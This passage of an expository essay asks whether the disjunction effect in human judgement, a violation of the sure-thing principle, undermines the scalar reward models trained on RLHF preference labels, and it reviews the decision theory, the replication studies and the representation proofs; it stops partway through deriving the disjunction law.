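# Disjunction effects in human preference labels and what scalar reward models learn from them

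## Reward models, preference labels and the sure-thing principle

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from human judgements. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and record which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a single number. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. The method treats the annotators' choices as evidence of how good each response is.

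In the early 1990s, psychologists reported that people sometimes choose one option when they know an event happened, choose the same option when they know it didn't, but choose the other option when they don't know whether it happened. This pattern, called the disjunction effect, violates the sure-thing principle, a rule of rational choice that most people accept as soon as they hear it. If annotators judge responses this way, a single number per response may not represent what they want, and raising that number may not give them more of it.

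### How annotators label pairs

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives a simple example in which a user asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Response A attributes the color to Rayleigh scattering, in which the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B is a vague answer about light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator marks A as better.

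Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators usually mark a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have five points with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work used eight points and so allowed no ties. Anthropic still reduced each rating to a binary signal before training, so "slightly better" and "far better" became the same label. The developers of Llama 2 tried to keep the strength of preference by requiring a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the annotator felt strongly, but the Llama 3 team dropped the idea after seeing diminishing gains.

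A "chosen" response is only better than the alternative the annotator saw, and both may be wrong. The label also doesn't record what the annotator knew or guessed about the user. A state is a fact of this kind, relevant to the choice and either known or unknown to the chooser.

Most labels for the best-known models come from professional workers following long written instructions, though companies also gather some from users inside their products. According to Lambert, by 2026 nobody had released an open model together with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the balance of human and AI-generated labels behind the latest models is unknown. This limits what anyone can conclude about current systems, because a quirk of human judgement can reach a reward model only through human labels or through an AI labeller that has picked up the same quirk.

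### From labels to scores

A scalar reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). In practice it is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs the number at the end of the response. To connect numbers with labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for turning strengths into probabilities of winning. Write d for the score difference, r(x, A) − r(x, B). Then

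P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all labelled pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 1.5 and the vague answer 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the Rayleigh answer is σ(1), or about 0.73. If the annotator prefers it, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator picks the vague answer, the loss is about 1.31, and training narrows the gap by more. If 73 of a hundred annotators chose the Rayleigh answer, a difference of about 1 would give the lowest loss. Adding ten to both scores would not change the loss, because the formula uses only their difference.

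In real reward-modelling data, a response is typically compared with one other response, and only once rather than a hundred times. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with public chatbot arenas, where visitors vote on anonymous models. One arena had collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. With so little data on each response, a reward model has to infer scores from what similar prompts and responses have in common, using a single annotator's choice in place of a measured probability.

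Sun and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness conditions, a neural network trained this way recovers the true score differences as the data grow. The proof assumes that a true reward function produced the labels, so it doesn't cover annotators whose choices come from no such function, a possibility the disjunction effect raises. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation rather than a law of nature.

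### From scores to a trained language model

The language model in training is the policy: for each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. Developers train it to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy, starting model).

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Lambert explains that the policy usually receives one reward for the whole response rather than a reward for each word.

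The expectation in the objective is an average over training prompts and the responses the policy produces, whereas expected utility in theories of rational choice is an average of an option's value across possible states of the world, weighted by the probability of each state. The standard pipeline doesn't compute expected utility. If a prompt leaves a relevant fact open, the reward model still gives the response one score, and it was the annotator who weighed the possibilities, if anyone did.

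OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe: instruction tuning on about 10,000 examples, a reward model trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Later recipes are longer and more varied. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek R1 was trained mainly on reasoning problems with checkable answers, with preference reward models added near the end to improve its responses more generally. Preference labels now matter most where no program can check the answer, as with advice, explanation and tone. Those prompts are also the most likely to leave out something about the user.

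### The sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the sure-thing principle in 1954 with a story about a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes the coming presidential election matters to the decision. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and decides that he would. He decides the same for the Republican. So he should buy without knowing who will win. In general, a person who would prefer one act to another if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it had not, should prefer that act without knowing whether it happened.

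The principle requires that the act not change the probability of the event. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) illustrates this with a variant of the election example by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In it, the election is for mayor, buying the property would help the Democrat win, and this Democrat would be a disaster for the city. Buying is a good deal after the election whoever won, but it may be a terrible idea beforehand because it makes the Democrat's victory more likely. Pearl shows that the principle holds as long as the act has no causal influence on the event, even if the two are correlated.

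If the proviso holds, and buying beats not buying by 3 units of utility under one winner and by 1 under the other, then its overall advantage is a weighted average of 3 and 1, which is positive whatever the weights. Annotation normally meets the proviso, since selecting a response does not change the facts of the user's life.

Savage did not build his theory on this version. It depends on what a person knows, and he wanted axioms about preferences alone. His formal axiom, which he labelled P2, concerns common consequences. Take two acts that pay differently if an event E happens and identically if it does not:

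| Act | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | a | c |
| g | b | c |
| f′ | a | d |
| g′ | b | d |

P2 requires anyone who prefers f to g to also prefer f′ to g′, because the shared payoff, whether c or d, should make no difference. Nobody in this set-up learns anything about E.

Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, proves that P2, together with transitive preferences, implies the dominance version about the businessman, but that the dominance version does not imply P2. His counterexample is a person who likes to receive the same prize whether or not E happens. If the payoff when E fails is a, this person wants a when E happens; if it is b, they want b. This violates P2 but not the dominance version, which requires a settled preference between a and b "given E" that this person doesn't have.

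The size of the gap depends on what "preferring given E" means. Liu requires the preference to hold for every outcome the two acts could share when E fails. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, state a dominance condition that requires the preference to hold for only one such shared outcome, and show that this condition is equivalent to P2. They also point out that nearly all decision theorists now use "sure-thing principle" to mean P2, although Savage meant it as a looser idea behind several of his axioms.

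A study that tells some people the outcome of an event and doesn't tell others tests the businessman's version, which is what research on the disjunction effect means by the "sure-thing principle". A violation found this way is evidence against P2 only if we assume that a person's choice after learning the outcome reveals the preference they already held, conditional on that outcome, before learning it.

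### The disjunction effect

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, gave the pattern its name. For one person and one option it looks like this:

yes if the event happened, yes if it did not, no if the person does not know.

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, a companion paper from the same year, the event is another player's move in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either competes or cooperates. Many subjects competed when they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they did not know it. Other experiments use a bet that the subject has already won or lost. Tversky and Shafir suggest that people often have a good reason to accept an option given one outcome and a different good reason given the other, but may have no clear reason when they don't know the outcome.

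The definition concerns a single person. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, distinguish it from a looser usage in which a smaller share of a group says yes when the state is unknown than in either known state. This group pattern can occur even if no member violates the sure-thing principle.

In a constructed example of the same pattern in preference labels, a user waiting for a cholesterol test result asks whether to join a gym today. Response A recommends joining, and response B recommends waiting for the result. If an annotator is told that the result was bad, they prefer A because the user needs the exercise. If they are told that it was good, they still prefer A because the user should maintain the good result. Without knowing the result, they prefer B.

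### Two meanings of "misrepresent"

A reward model could misrepresent this annotator by failing to predict the labels. Suppose the annotator's screen showed the test result but the text given to the reward model did not. The model would then be trained on conflicting labels for the same input, and it can assign only one score difference to that input. If the three conditions occur equally often, the loss is lowest when the difference is about 0.69, which predicts that the annotator chooses A two-thirds of the time in every condition. The annotator actually chooses A every time in two of the conditions and never in the third.

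A reward model could also predict every label well and still lead to a choice the annotator rejects, because of how somebody combines or optimises the scores. Suppose the input includes the test result whenever the annotator knew it, and the model accurately learns that joining the gym scores 2 points above waiting when the result is bad, 2 above when it is good, and 2 below when it is unknown. A system that handled the unknown case by averaging the differences for the two possible results would get +2, whatever probabilities it used, and recommend joining. But the annotator chose waiting when the result was unknown. Whether the annotator or the average is right is a separate question.

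Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need accurate label probabilities as long as it ranks responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough for a system that generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, but not for one that averages scores. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 3 rank three responses in the same order as scores of 0, 2 and 3. An even mixture of the worst and best responses averages 1.5 in both cases, which is higher than the middle response's score in the first case and lower in the second.

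There appears to be no published study that tests RLHF labels for the disjunction effect by having the same annotators judge the same pair of responses three times, once knowing that some state holds, once knowing that it doesn't, and once not knowing. Any conclusion about RLHF therefore has to combine several kinds of indirect evidence. Choice experiments, mostly with bets and games, measure how often people show the pattern. Mathematical results establish which patterns a utility function, a probability or a scalar score can represent. Annotation studies measure how labels change when annotators learn more about the user or the purpose of a request, and training studies measure what reward models learn from labels that depend on context. The weakest step is probably the one from bets to text, because annotators, unlike gamblers, don't live with the outcomes of their choices.

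## Experiments on choosing with an unknown outcome

### The original gamble

Tversky and Shafir asked 98 people to imagine that they had just played a game with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and to say whether they would play it again. Each person answered three versions of the question. In the first, they had won the first game. In the second, given seven days later, they had lost it. In the third, given ten days after that, they did not know the outcome. The bet on offer was the same every time, and no real money was at stake.

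After a win, 69% of people accepted the second bet, and after a loss, 59% did. When people did not know the outcome of the first bet, only 36% accepted. Tversky and Shafir also gave each version to a separate group of 71 people, and the figures barely changed: 69%, 57% and 38%.

The same 98 people answered all three versions, so their answers can show directly whether any one person violated the sure-thing principle, which a population-level dip like this can't prove. *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, 2020) reports how often each combination of answers occurred. Forty people accepted after a win and also after a loss, and 26 of them (65%) refused when they did not know the outcome. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens count another four who did the opposite, refusing after either known outcome and accepting when it was unknown, so 30 of the 98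 violated the principle.

Oddly, subjects' answers in the two known states barely predicted their answers in the unknown state. Of the 40 people who accepted in both known states, 35% accepted in the unknown state, compared with 37% of the 46 who accepted in just one and 33% of the 12 who accepted in neither. Perhaps people think differently when they don't know the outcome, and their reasons for the other two answers no longer count. Another possibility is that people who see a hypothetical bet again after ten days answer more or less afresh. That can't explain why acceptance dropped to 36%, especially as separate groups showed the same drop. But it could explain a good part of the 65% who refused in the unknown state after accepting in both known states, because if acceptance drops for any reason and answers are only loosely related from week to week, many people who accepted twice will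 refuse the third time.

### Paying to find out, and playing against someone

In Tversky and Shafir's other well-known problem, a student has just taken an exam and sees a very cheap holiday in Hawaii, on an offer that ends tomorrow. The lecture notes *Decision Making & Reasoning* list three options: buy the holiday, don't buy it, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open until the day after tomorrow. One group imagined that they had passed the exam, another that they had failed, and a third that they did not know yet but would by the time the extended offer ended. The holiday can seem like a reward to people who know they passed, or a consolation to people who know they failed. Many in the third group chose to pay the $5 and wait.

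The fee is a waste for someone who would buy the holiday whatever the result, but someone who would go only after a pass has a good reason to pay it. With separate groups, it is hard to tell how many people of each kind there were.

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky attribute the reversals in the prisoner's dilemma, where the unknown is the other player's move, to people not properly considering each branch of a decision tree. They explain other puzzles the same way, including Wason's selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Several groups have since repeated the game, but Gelastopoulos and Le Mens point out that some of them had the same people play every version and still analysed only the group percentages, which can't show how many individuals reversed their choice. Choices in a game are also harder to interpret than choices about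 a coin toss, because players may cooperate in the hope that the other person is reasoning as they are.

### Later attempts to repeat the gamble

In 2001 Kühberger, Komunska and Perner published a series of experiments on the two-step gamble. According to Broekaert and colleagues, the experiments found no significant disjunction effect with the original stakes converted to Austrian schillings, with smaller stakes, or when the same people answered every version. They also found none with real money. In that condition, the researchers had students risk their own money and cancelled the debts at the end.

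Lambdin and Burdsal objected in 2007 that most of these comparisons could not test the sure-thing principle. They argued that researchers need to test the same people in all three conditions and should count only those who accept the gamble in both known states. They thought Kühberger's data might show a significant effect after all if analyzed this way. They also ran the gamble experiment themselves with 55 people.

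Broekaert and colleagues then ran two online experiments with American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The first included a group of 94 people who answered all three versions in random order. The second had 1,119 complete responses, and the researchers analysed the 822 from people who passed an attention check. All the bets were imaginary, with five levels of stakes from a $50 win or $25 loss up to a $400 win or $200 loss. In the unknown condition, the researchers stated explicitly that the player had either won or lost, so that nobody could read "unknown" as a third outcome.

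The table below covers only experiments in which each person answered all three versions. For Broekaert and colleagues, it uses the answers at the original $200 and $100 stakes. The acceptance rates for the later studies and all figures in the last column were calculated by adding up the published shares for each combination of answers.

| Experiment | People | Accept after win | Accept after loss | Accept when unknown | Of those who accept in both known states, share who refuse when unknown |
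|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | 98 | 69% | 59% | 36% | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Kühberger and colleagues | 35 | 80% | 37% | 43% | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 55 | 64% | 47% | 38% | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Broekaert and colleagues, random order | 94 | 45% | 66% | 60% | about 18% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known states first | 407 | 60% | 73% | 67% | 33 of 184 (18%) |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown state first | 415 | 58% | 65% | 70% | 27 of 161 (17%) |

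Only Lambdin and Burdsal's data repeat the population-level dip, and it is smaller than the original. The 23% rate for Kühberger and colleagues comes from only thirteen people, so the true rate could easily be twice that or half. The large samples have the lowest rates. Broekaert and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet after a loss than after a win, the reverse of earlier findings, so even choices made with a known outcome are not very stable across studies.

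Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated both the gamble and the holiday problem with 890 people, also on Mechanical Turk. They measured the effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 when answers don't depend on the condition and 1 when they depend on it completely. For the holiday problem, V was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37), compared with 0.22 in the original, so the finding that people pay to know the outcome replicated and was, if anything, stronger. For the gamble, V was 0.11, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 0.26 in the original.

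Ziano and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to a new design in which each person answered every version. The results were very similar to those from separate groups. The paying-to-know effect replicated, but the gamble effect did not. This makes it less likely that the choice of design explains the failed gamble replications. V measures how much the answers shift between conditions, not how many people are violators. A large shift in the holiday problem is compatible with many different numbers of people who would have bought the holiday either way.

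The delays might still explain why Broekaert's experiment did not reproduce the original gamble result. Tversky and Shafir left days between their versions, whereas Broekaert's participants finished everything in about ten minutes and could remember their earlier answers. There is some sign of this in the data. In the group that saw the known states first, 82% of those who had accepted in both accepted again when the outcome was unknown, compared with about 63% of those who had accepted in one and 28% of those who had accepted in neither. The original subjects' answers were not consistent in this way. An annotator who sees a pair of responses once has no earlier answer to be consistent with, so in this respect labelling is closer to the original design. But a wish to be consistent can't explain why the effect also failed to replicate with separate groups, as Kühberger and colleagues and Ziano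 and colleagues found, because those participants had no earlier answer to remember.

### The order of the questions

The second experiment by Broekaert and colleagues tested the effect of the order in which participants saw the bets. Half the participants first got a block of bets where they knew the outcome of an earlier game, then a block where they did not. The other half got the blocks in reverse order. Both blocks also contained single bets with no earlier game.

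Participants who saw the known states first showed no population-level dip in acceptance when the outcome was unknown. Participants who saw the unknown state first accepted more often when they did not know the outcome than after either a win or a loss, which nobody had predicted.

Broekaert and colleagues then split the participants by risk aversion. About half (393) had accepted all ten single bets and were classed as less risk averse. Neither order produced a significant dip or rise in this group. Most of the pattern came from the other 429, who were more risk averse. When the known states came first, these participants accepted less often in the unknown state, but the evidence for this dip is weak (p = 0.045, or 0.062 after a correction for tied scores). When the unknown state came first, they accepted more often in it than in either known state, and the evidence for this rise is strong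 (p = 0.0002 or less for each comparison).

So the effect changes sign with the order of the blocks. Broekaert and colleagues explain this by a carry-over from the first block to the second, and they fit the data with a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. A simpler explanation may be that risk-averse participants gradually become less willing to accept imaginary bets over a session, since they accepted fewer in whichever block came second. Acceptance would then be lower in the unknown block than in the known one when the unknown block came last, and higher when it came first, even if uncertainty had no effect. This is an inference from the pattern, and the researchers did not test it.

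Tversky and Shafir always put the unknown version last, so the same drift could have added to their dip. Drift can't account for all of the dip, because it was just as large when separate groups each answered only once.

### Why people might do this

Tversky and Shafir's idea of missing reasons applies easily to the gamble. After a win you are playing with money you have just gained, and after a loss you have a chance to win back what you lost, but if you don't know the outcome, you have neither reason to accept. You could still work out that you would accept either way, but according to *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, people are often reluctant to think through each case. As evidence, Tversky and Shafir report that people obey the sure-thing principle once they know what they would prefer under each outcome.

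This account explains the holiday problem well. A reward and a consolation are different reasons for the same trip, and paying $5 is a way to get one of them. It explains the order effect less well. If awareness of the known cases removes the violation, people who have just answered those cases should be the least likely to show a dip in acceptance, but among risk-averse participants a dip appeared only when the known cases came first. Missing reasons also can't easily explain a rise in acceptance when the outcome is unknown.

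Tversky and Shafir also gave a more formal account based on prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. In this account, people who know the outcome of the first bet add it to the possible results of the second, while people who don't know it judge the second bet from zero.

To see how this produces the effect, suppose for illustration that a gain of x dollars is worth √x and a loss of x dollars is worth −2√x. The attraction of the second bet is its average value minus the value of stopping:

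After a win: ½√400 + ½√100 − √200 ≈ +0.9

After a loss: ½√100 + ½(−2√200) − (−2√100) ≈ +10.9

Unknown: ½√200 + ½(−2√100) − 0 ≈ −2.9

The bet is attractive in both known states and unattractive in the unknown one. After a win, the player can't end up below zero, so the doubled weight on losses doesn't apply. After a loss, the player is already below zero and values the chance to recover. When the outcome is unknown, the player judges the bet from zero, where a possible loss gets double weight. Under this account, the player does consider the consequences of each option, but from a starting point that changes with what they know.

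Broekaert and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this account. With a value function of this shape, doubling the stakes multiplies all three numbers by the same factor, so a bet that is attractive after a win or a loss should become more attractive as the stakes rise. Their participants instead accepted less often at higher stakes. The account also predicts only a dip, so it cannot explain the rise they found when the unknown state came first. They also tried logarithmic and exponential value functions, but neither fixed the problem with stakes.

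Bagassi and Macchi (2006), in *Pragmatic Approach to Decision Making under Uncertainty*, attribute the effect to the text of the problems. They argue that both the gamble and the Hawaii problem introduce goals irrelevant to the choice, and that readers reasonably take these goals as part of the question. After they rewrote the problems, the effect no longer depended on whether the outcome was uncertain. The option to pay $5 to wait seems a likely example, since nobody would think of it if the problem didn't offer it, and offering it suggests that finding out the outcome is worth something.

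The wording account fits the overall record fairly well, because an effect caused by the text would be strong in one problem and erratic in another, which is roughly what researchers have found. But it doesn't explain why Ziano and colleagues failed to get the original result in a very close replication of the gamble. Whichever account is right, the gamble and the holiday problem probably don't share a cause. Missing reasons and a misleading option both remain plausible explanations for the holiday problem, but it is unclear whether the gamble produces much of an effect to explain.

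### Asking people to suppose

Tversky and Shafir's claim that people don't think through the cases has better support from economists who were studying other puzzles. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2023) used five problems in which the choice affects the payoff in one event but not in another. They presented each problem in its usual form and in a state-by-state form, which told participants what they would get if their choice didn't matter and asked them to choose assuming that it did. In both forms, participants chose before learning which event had occurred, so the forms differ only in presentation.

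In the election problem, a jar holds seven white balls and three black ones, and the experimenters draw one. The participant and two computers then vote on its colour, and the participant earns $5 if the majority is right. Both computers vote white if the ball is white, and they split if it is black. The participant's vote therefore matters only when the ball is black, so the right vote is always black. In the usual form of the problem, 84.8% of participants voted white, presumably because most of the balls are white. When the experimenters asked participants how they would vote if the computers had split, 46.0% chose white.

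Different groups of people saw the two forms compared below. An "anomaly" is a choice or pair of choices that conflicts with Savage's P2 or with dominance.

| Problem | Typical anomaly | Usual form | State-by-state form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Voting for the more common colour | 84.8% | 46.0% |
| Ellsberg urn | Preferring bets with known odds, even when this makes two choices inconsistent | 57.7% | 27.8% |
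| Common-ratio Allais | Switching from a safe to a risky option when both become less likely to pay | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Auction | Bidding more than the item is worth | 32.3% | 12.9% |
| Common-consequence Allais | Switching options when a payoff they share changes | 19.1% | 28.6% |

In four problems the anomaly rate roughly halved. In the common-consequence Allais problem it went up, but the difference was not statistically significant.

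Esponda and Vespa also had 131 people answer both forms. The share who gave different answers to what was the same question ranged from 19.9% in the auction to 72.5% in the Ellsberg problem. The Ellsberg problem has two questions, and a change on either one counted, so someone answering with coin flips would have changed at least one answer 75% of the time. The direction of the changes is better evidence. In the election problem, 42% of people moved from the wrong vote to the right one, and about 4% moved the other way. In the Ellsberg problem, where neither question has a right answer on its own, the changes were more mixed, with 36.6% of people becoming consistent and 13% becoming inconsistent.

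The state-by-state form both points out that the choice matters only in one event and asks people to imagine being in that event. To separate these effects, Esponda and Vespa gave 71 other people a version that explained the payoffs but did not ask them to imagine being in the event. In the election problem, 77.5% still voted white, close to the 84.8% in the usual form. In the Ellsberg problem, 43.7% were inconsistent, about halfway between the rates in the other two forms. Neither figure differs significantly from that in the usual form, and both are significantly higher than in the state-by-state form. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking people to imagine the event, though the explanation alone might have helped a little in the Ellsberg problem, since a small effect could go undetected with 71 people.

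These five problems, four of them with real payments, show that many people who could work through the cases don't do so unless someone asks. They aren't disjunction effects in the sense of the gamble, because the choice matters in only one event and nobody compares two known states with an unknown one. Annotators with an ambiguous prompt are in much the same position as these participants. Even if told in the instructions that the user could be a beginner or an expert, they may never ask themselves which response they would choose for the beginner.

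### How common the effect is

In the gamble, 31% of Tversky and Shafir's 98 subjects violated the sure-thing principle in one direction or the other. In the later experiments in the table, the figure was between 11% and 18% of all participants.

Even these lower figures are probably too high, because people are not perfectly consistent. Suppose someone accepts the bet 80% of the time, whatever they know about the first game. This person has no disjunction effect, but if they answer each of the three versions once, their answers have a 16% chance of looking like a violation. The rates in the large replications are no higher than 16%. Broekaert and colleagues also caution against reading too much into single answers, and conclude that their data contain no evidence that anyone violated the principle.

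The direction of the violations supports them. If uncertainty takes away people's reasons for accepting, most violators should accept in both known states and refuse in the unknown one, which is the classic direction. In the original study, 65% of people who accepted in both known states refused in the unknown one, while 33% of those who refused in both accepted in the unknown one. In Broekaert's second experiment, the second kind of reversal was more common. Of the people who refused in both known states, 28% accepted in the unknown state when the known states came first, and 44% did when the unknown state came first, compared with 18% and 17% for reversals in the classic direction.

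The best current estimate is that a real disjunction effect is rare in simple bets, and the original 65% should not be applied to preference labels. The finding that people will pay to learn an outcome is more robust, and it is closer to what happens in annotation than the gamble is. When one response asks the user a clarifying question and the other gives an answer that would be good in every likely case, an annotator who prefers the question is doing something like paying the $5.

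## Whether one utility or one probability can represent the choices

If a person's values depend only on outcomes, no assignment of values to the outcomes and probabilities to the states can fit all three of that person's choices in a disjunction effect. This is true even if the effect is rare. In a group, the three percentages can show the same pattern even when each member is consistent, and much of the research has not distinguished between the two cases.

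### One person, one utility function

Let u(x) be the value that a person puts on ending up with x dollars, and let p be their probability of having won the first bet. Write d_W for the expected utility of accepting the second bet minus the utility of stopping, when the person knows they won. Write d_L for the same difference when they know they lost. When they don't know, the value of each option is an average over the two states:

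value of accepting = p · (accepting after a win) + (1 − p) · (accepting after a loss)

value of stopping = p · (stopping after a win) + (1 − p) · (stopping after a loss)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the difference in the unknown state:

d_U = p · d_W + (1 − p) · d_L

So d_U always lies between d_W and d_L. If both are positive, d_U is positive too, and no choice of u or p can make it negative. The amounts in Tversky and Shafir's gamble show this directly:

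d_W = ½u(400) + ½u(100) − u(200)

d_L = ½u(100) + ½u(−200) − u(−100)

d_U = ¼u(400) + ½u(100) + ¼u(−200) − ½u(200) − ½u(−100)

The third line is half the sum of the first two for any function u, so neither risk aversion nor a special dislike of losses can make it negative when the first two are positive. The prospect-theory illustration in the previous section gave +0.9, +10.9 and −2.9, but the average of the first two is +5.9. Changing p could produce −2.9 only if the person assigned a probability of 138% to having won. The illustration produced a negative third value only because its starting point changed with what the person knew.

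The proof still works if the person replaces the correct probabilities with any positive weights, even ones that don't add up to one. Then d_U = w_W · d_W + w_L · d_L, which is still positive when d_W and d_L are. The result also holds for a pessimist who judges each option by its worse state, because if accepting beats stopping in both states, the worse result of accepting beats the worse result of stopping. In general, it holds for any rule that values each option state by state and ranks it higher when its value in both states rises.

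Blutner and beim Graben (2014), in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*, likewise conclude that replacing probabilities with non-additive event weights can't explain the disjunction effect, though it helps with some other puzzles. The proof doesn't apply to rules like the original prospect theory, which weights each final amount according to that amount's overall probability. A person who first merges the two bets into a single list of final amounts no longer gives a weight to each state, so d_U need not lie between the other two differences.

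### A utility that depends on knowledge

The more general solution is to let utility depend on what the person knows as well as on what happens. This fits the explanation in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* that people lack a clear reason to act when the result is unknown. Suppose the trip to Hawaii is worth 2 units less than it costs, and having a clear reason to go adds 5. Going is then worth 3 units more than staying at home after either a pass or a fail, but 2 units less when the result is unknown. This person consistently maximises expected utility, but "a trip as a reward" and "a trip for no clear reason" count as different outcomes.

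The same utility would also explain why people pay to wait for the result, even if they would go either way. In this example, the person gets 0 by staying home without knowing the result and 3 by going once they know it, so they should be willing to pay up to 3 units to find out.

The drawback is that the utility no longer depends on outcomes alone. The trip has a different value depending on whether the traveller has seen the exam mark, even when the flight, hotel, cost and mark are the same. Nobody can calculate the trip's value when the mark is unknown from its two values when the mark is known, because the three values are now independent.

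This freedom also makes the explanation very hard to refute. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns. Leaving ties aside, a utility over outcomes rules out two of them (yes, yes, no and no, no, yes), while a utility that depends on knowledge rules out none. It becomes testable only if we restrict how knowledge changes the values. Tversky and Shafir's version of prospect theory does this with a shifting starting point, but it wrongly predicted how people would respond to larger stakes.

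Yukalov and Sornette (2011), in *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement*, similarly criticize explanations based on reasons. They point out that someone who has just won could equally well reason that a second win is unlikely and it is better to keep the money. Someone who doesn't know the result could decide that it doesn't matter and try their luck again. Reasons can't predict which choice people will make if a reason is available for every choice.

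There is also some evidence that the unknown-state choice doesn't reflect a settled taste. People who think through both possible exam results still don't know which one they got, so a real dislike of travelling without knowing should remain. The findings in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* suggest that the dislike disappears, in which case the original choice probably came from not thinking the problem through. However, the order effect in the later gamble experiment is evidence against this explanation.

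A utility that depends on what a person knows seems more natural for text than for money. Advice to "bring your cholesterol down" suits a user who has a bad test result but would confuse one who is still waiting for the result. An annotator may reasonably value a response partly for how well it fits what the user knows. If so, it is not a mistake to judge the same response three different ways, one for each state of the user's knowledge.

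### A group with a dip and no violators

Percentages from a group are much easier to reconcile. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens give an example with two equally common types of people. One type accepts the second bet only after a win, the other accepts it only after a loss, and neither accepts it without knowing the result. The table adds illustrative utility differences to their example, assuming even odds of having won.

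| | After a win | After a loss | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | +1, accepts | −2, refuses | −0.5, refuses |
| Second type | −2, refuses | +1, accepts | −0.5, refuses |
| Share accepting | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Acceptance falls from 50% to zero when people don't know the state, even though everyone has an ordinary utility over outcomes and obeys the sure-thing principle. Each person mildly likes the bet in one state and strongly dislikes it in the other, so everyone rejects the bet when the state is unknown. The fall comes from counting answers without regard to how strongly people hold them. The group's average utility difference is −0.5 in all three conditions.

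Many researchers have nevertheless argued that a population-level dip breaks a law of probability. The law of total probability states that

P(accept) = P(win) · P(accept | win) + P(loss) · P(accept | loss).

By the law of total probability, P(accept) is a weighted average of the probabilities of accepting after a win and after a loss, so it can't be lower than both. Pothos and Busemeyer (2022), in *Quantum Cognition*, describe the disjunction effect as a violation of this law. Yukalov and Sornette treat the sure-thing principle as a theorem of probability: if accepting is more probable than refusing after a win, and also after a loss, then it is more probable overall. They conclude that people who break the principle do not follow classical probability.

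Gelastopoulos and Le Mens show that the theorem, though correct, doesn't apply to these experiments. P(accept | win) is the probability that someone accepts given that they won, whether or not they know it. This differs from the probability that someone accepts after being told they won, because being told changes how people behave. The experiments therefore involve two probability distributions, one for people who learn the result and one for people who don't.

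Take the 69%, 57% and 38% from the separate groups in the original gamble. People who don't know the result can't respond to it, so those who have in fact won accept at the same rate as those who have lost. With equal chances of winning and losing, the law holds in both conditions:

People who don't know: 0.38 = ½ · 0.38 + ½ · 0.38

People who know: 0.63 = ½ · 0.69 + ½ · 0.57

The equation 0.38 = ½ · 0.69 + ½ · 0.57 fails. Its left side is the acceptance rate among people who were not told the result, and its right side is the average rate among people who were. The two would be equal if telling people the result did not change the overall acceptance rate. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens found no argument in the literature for this assumption, and the two types in their example show why it can be false.

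Broekaert and colleagues are more careful than most to say that by violating the law they mean violating a prediction derived from it. They also say that people may not think of an unknown result as simply "win or loss". Gelastopoulos and Le Mens limit their argument to experiments that reveal the result, so it doesn't cover studies that ask participants to guess it.

### The disjunction law

The sure-thing principle puts some limits on group percentages. Suppose 90% of people accept after a win and 80% after a loss. At most 10% + 20% = 30% refuse in at least one of these cases, so at least 70% accept in both. If everyone obeys the principle, at least 70% must also accept when they don't know whether they won or lost.

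To generalise, let x_A be the share who accept when they know that an event happened, x_notA the share who accept when they know it didn't, and x_U the share who accept when they don't know. At most (1 − x_A) + (1 − x_notA) refuse in at least one known state. The rest, at least x_A + x_notA − 1, accept in both and so must accept in the unknown state. Similarly, at most x_A + x_notA accept in at least one known state. Everyone else refuses in both and must refuse in the unknown state. Together these give the disjunction law:

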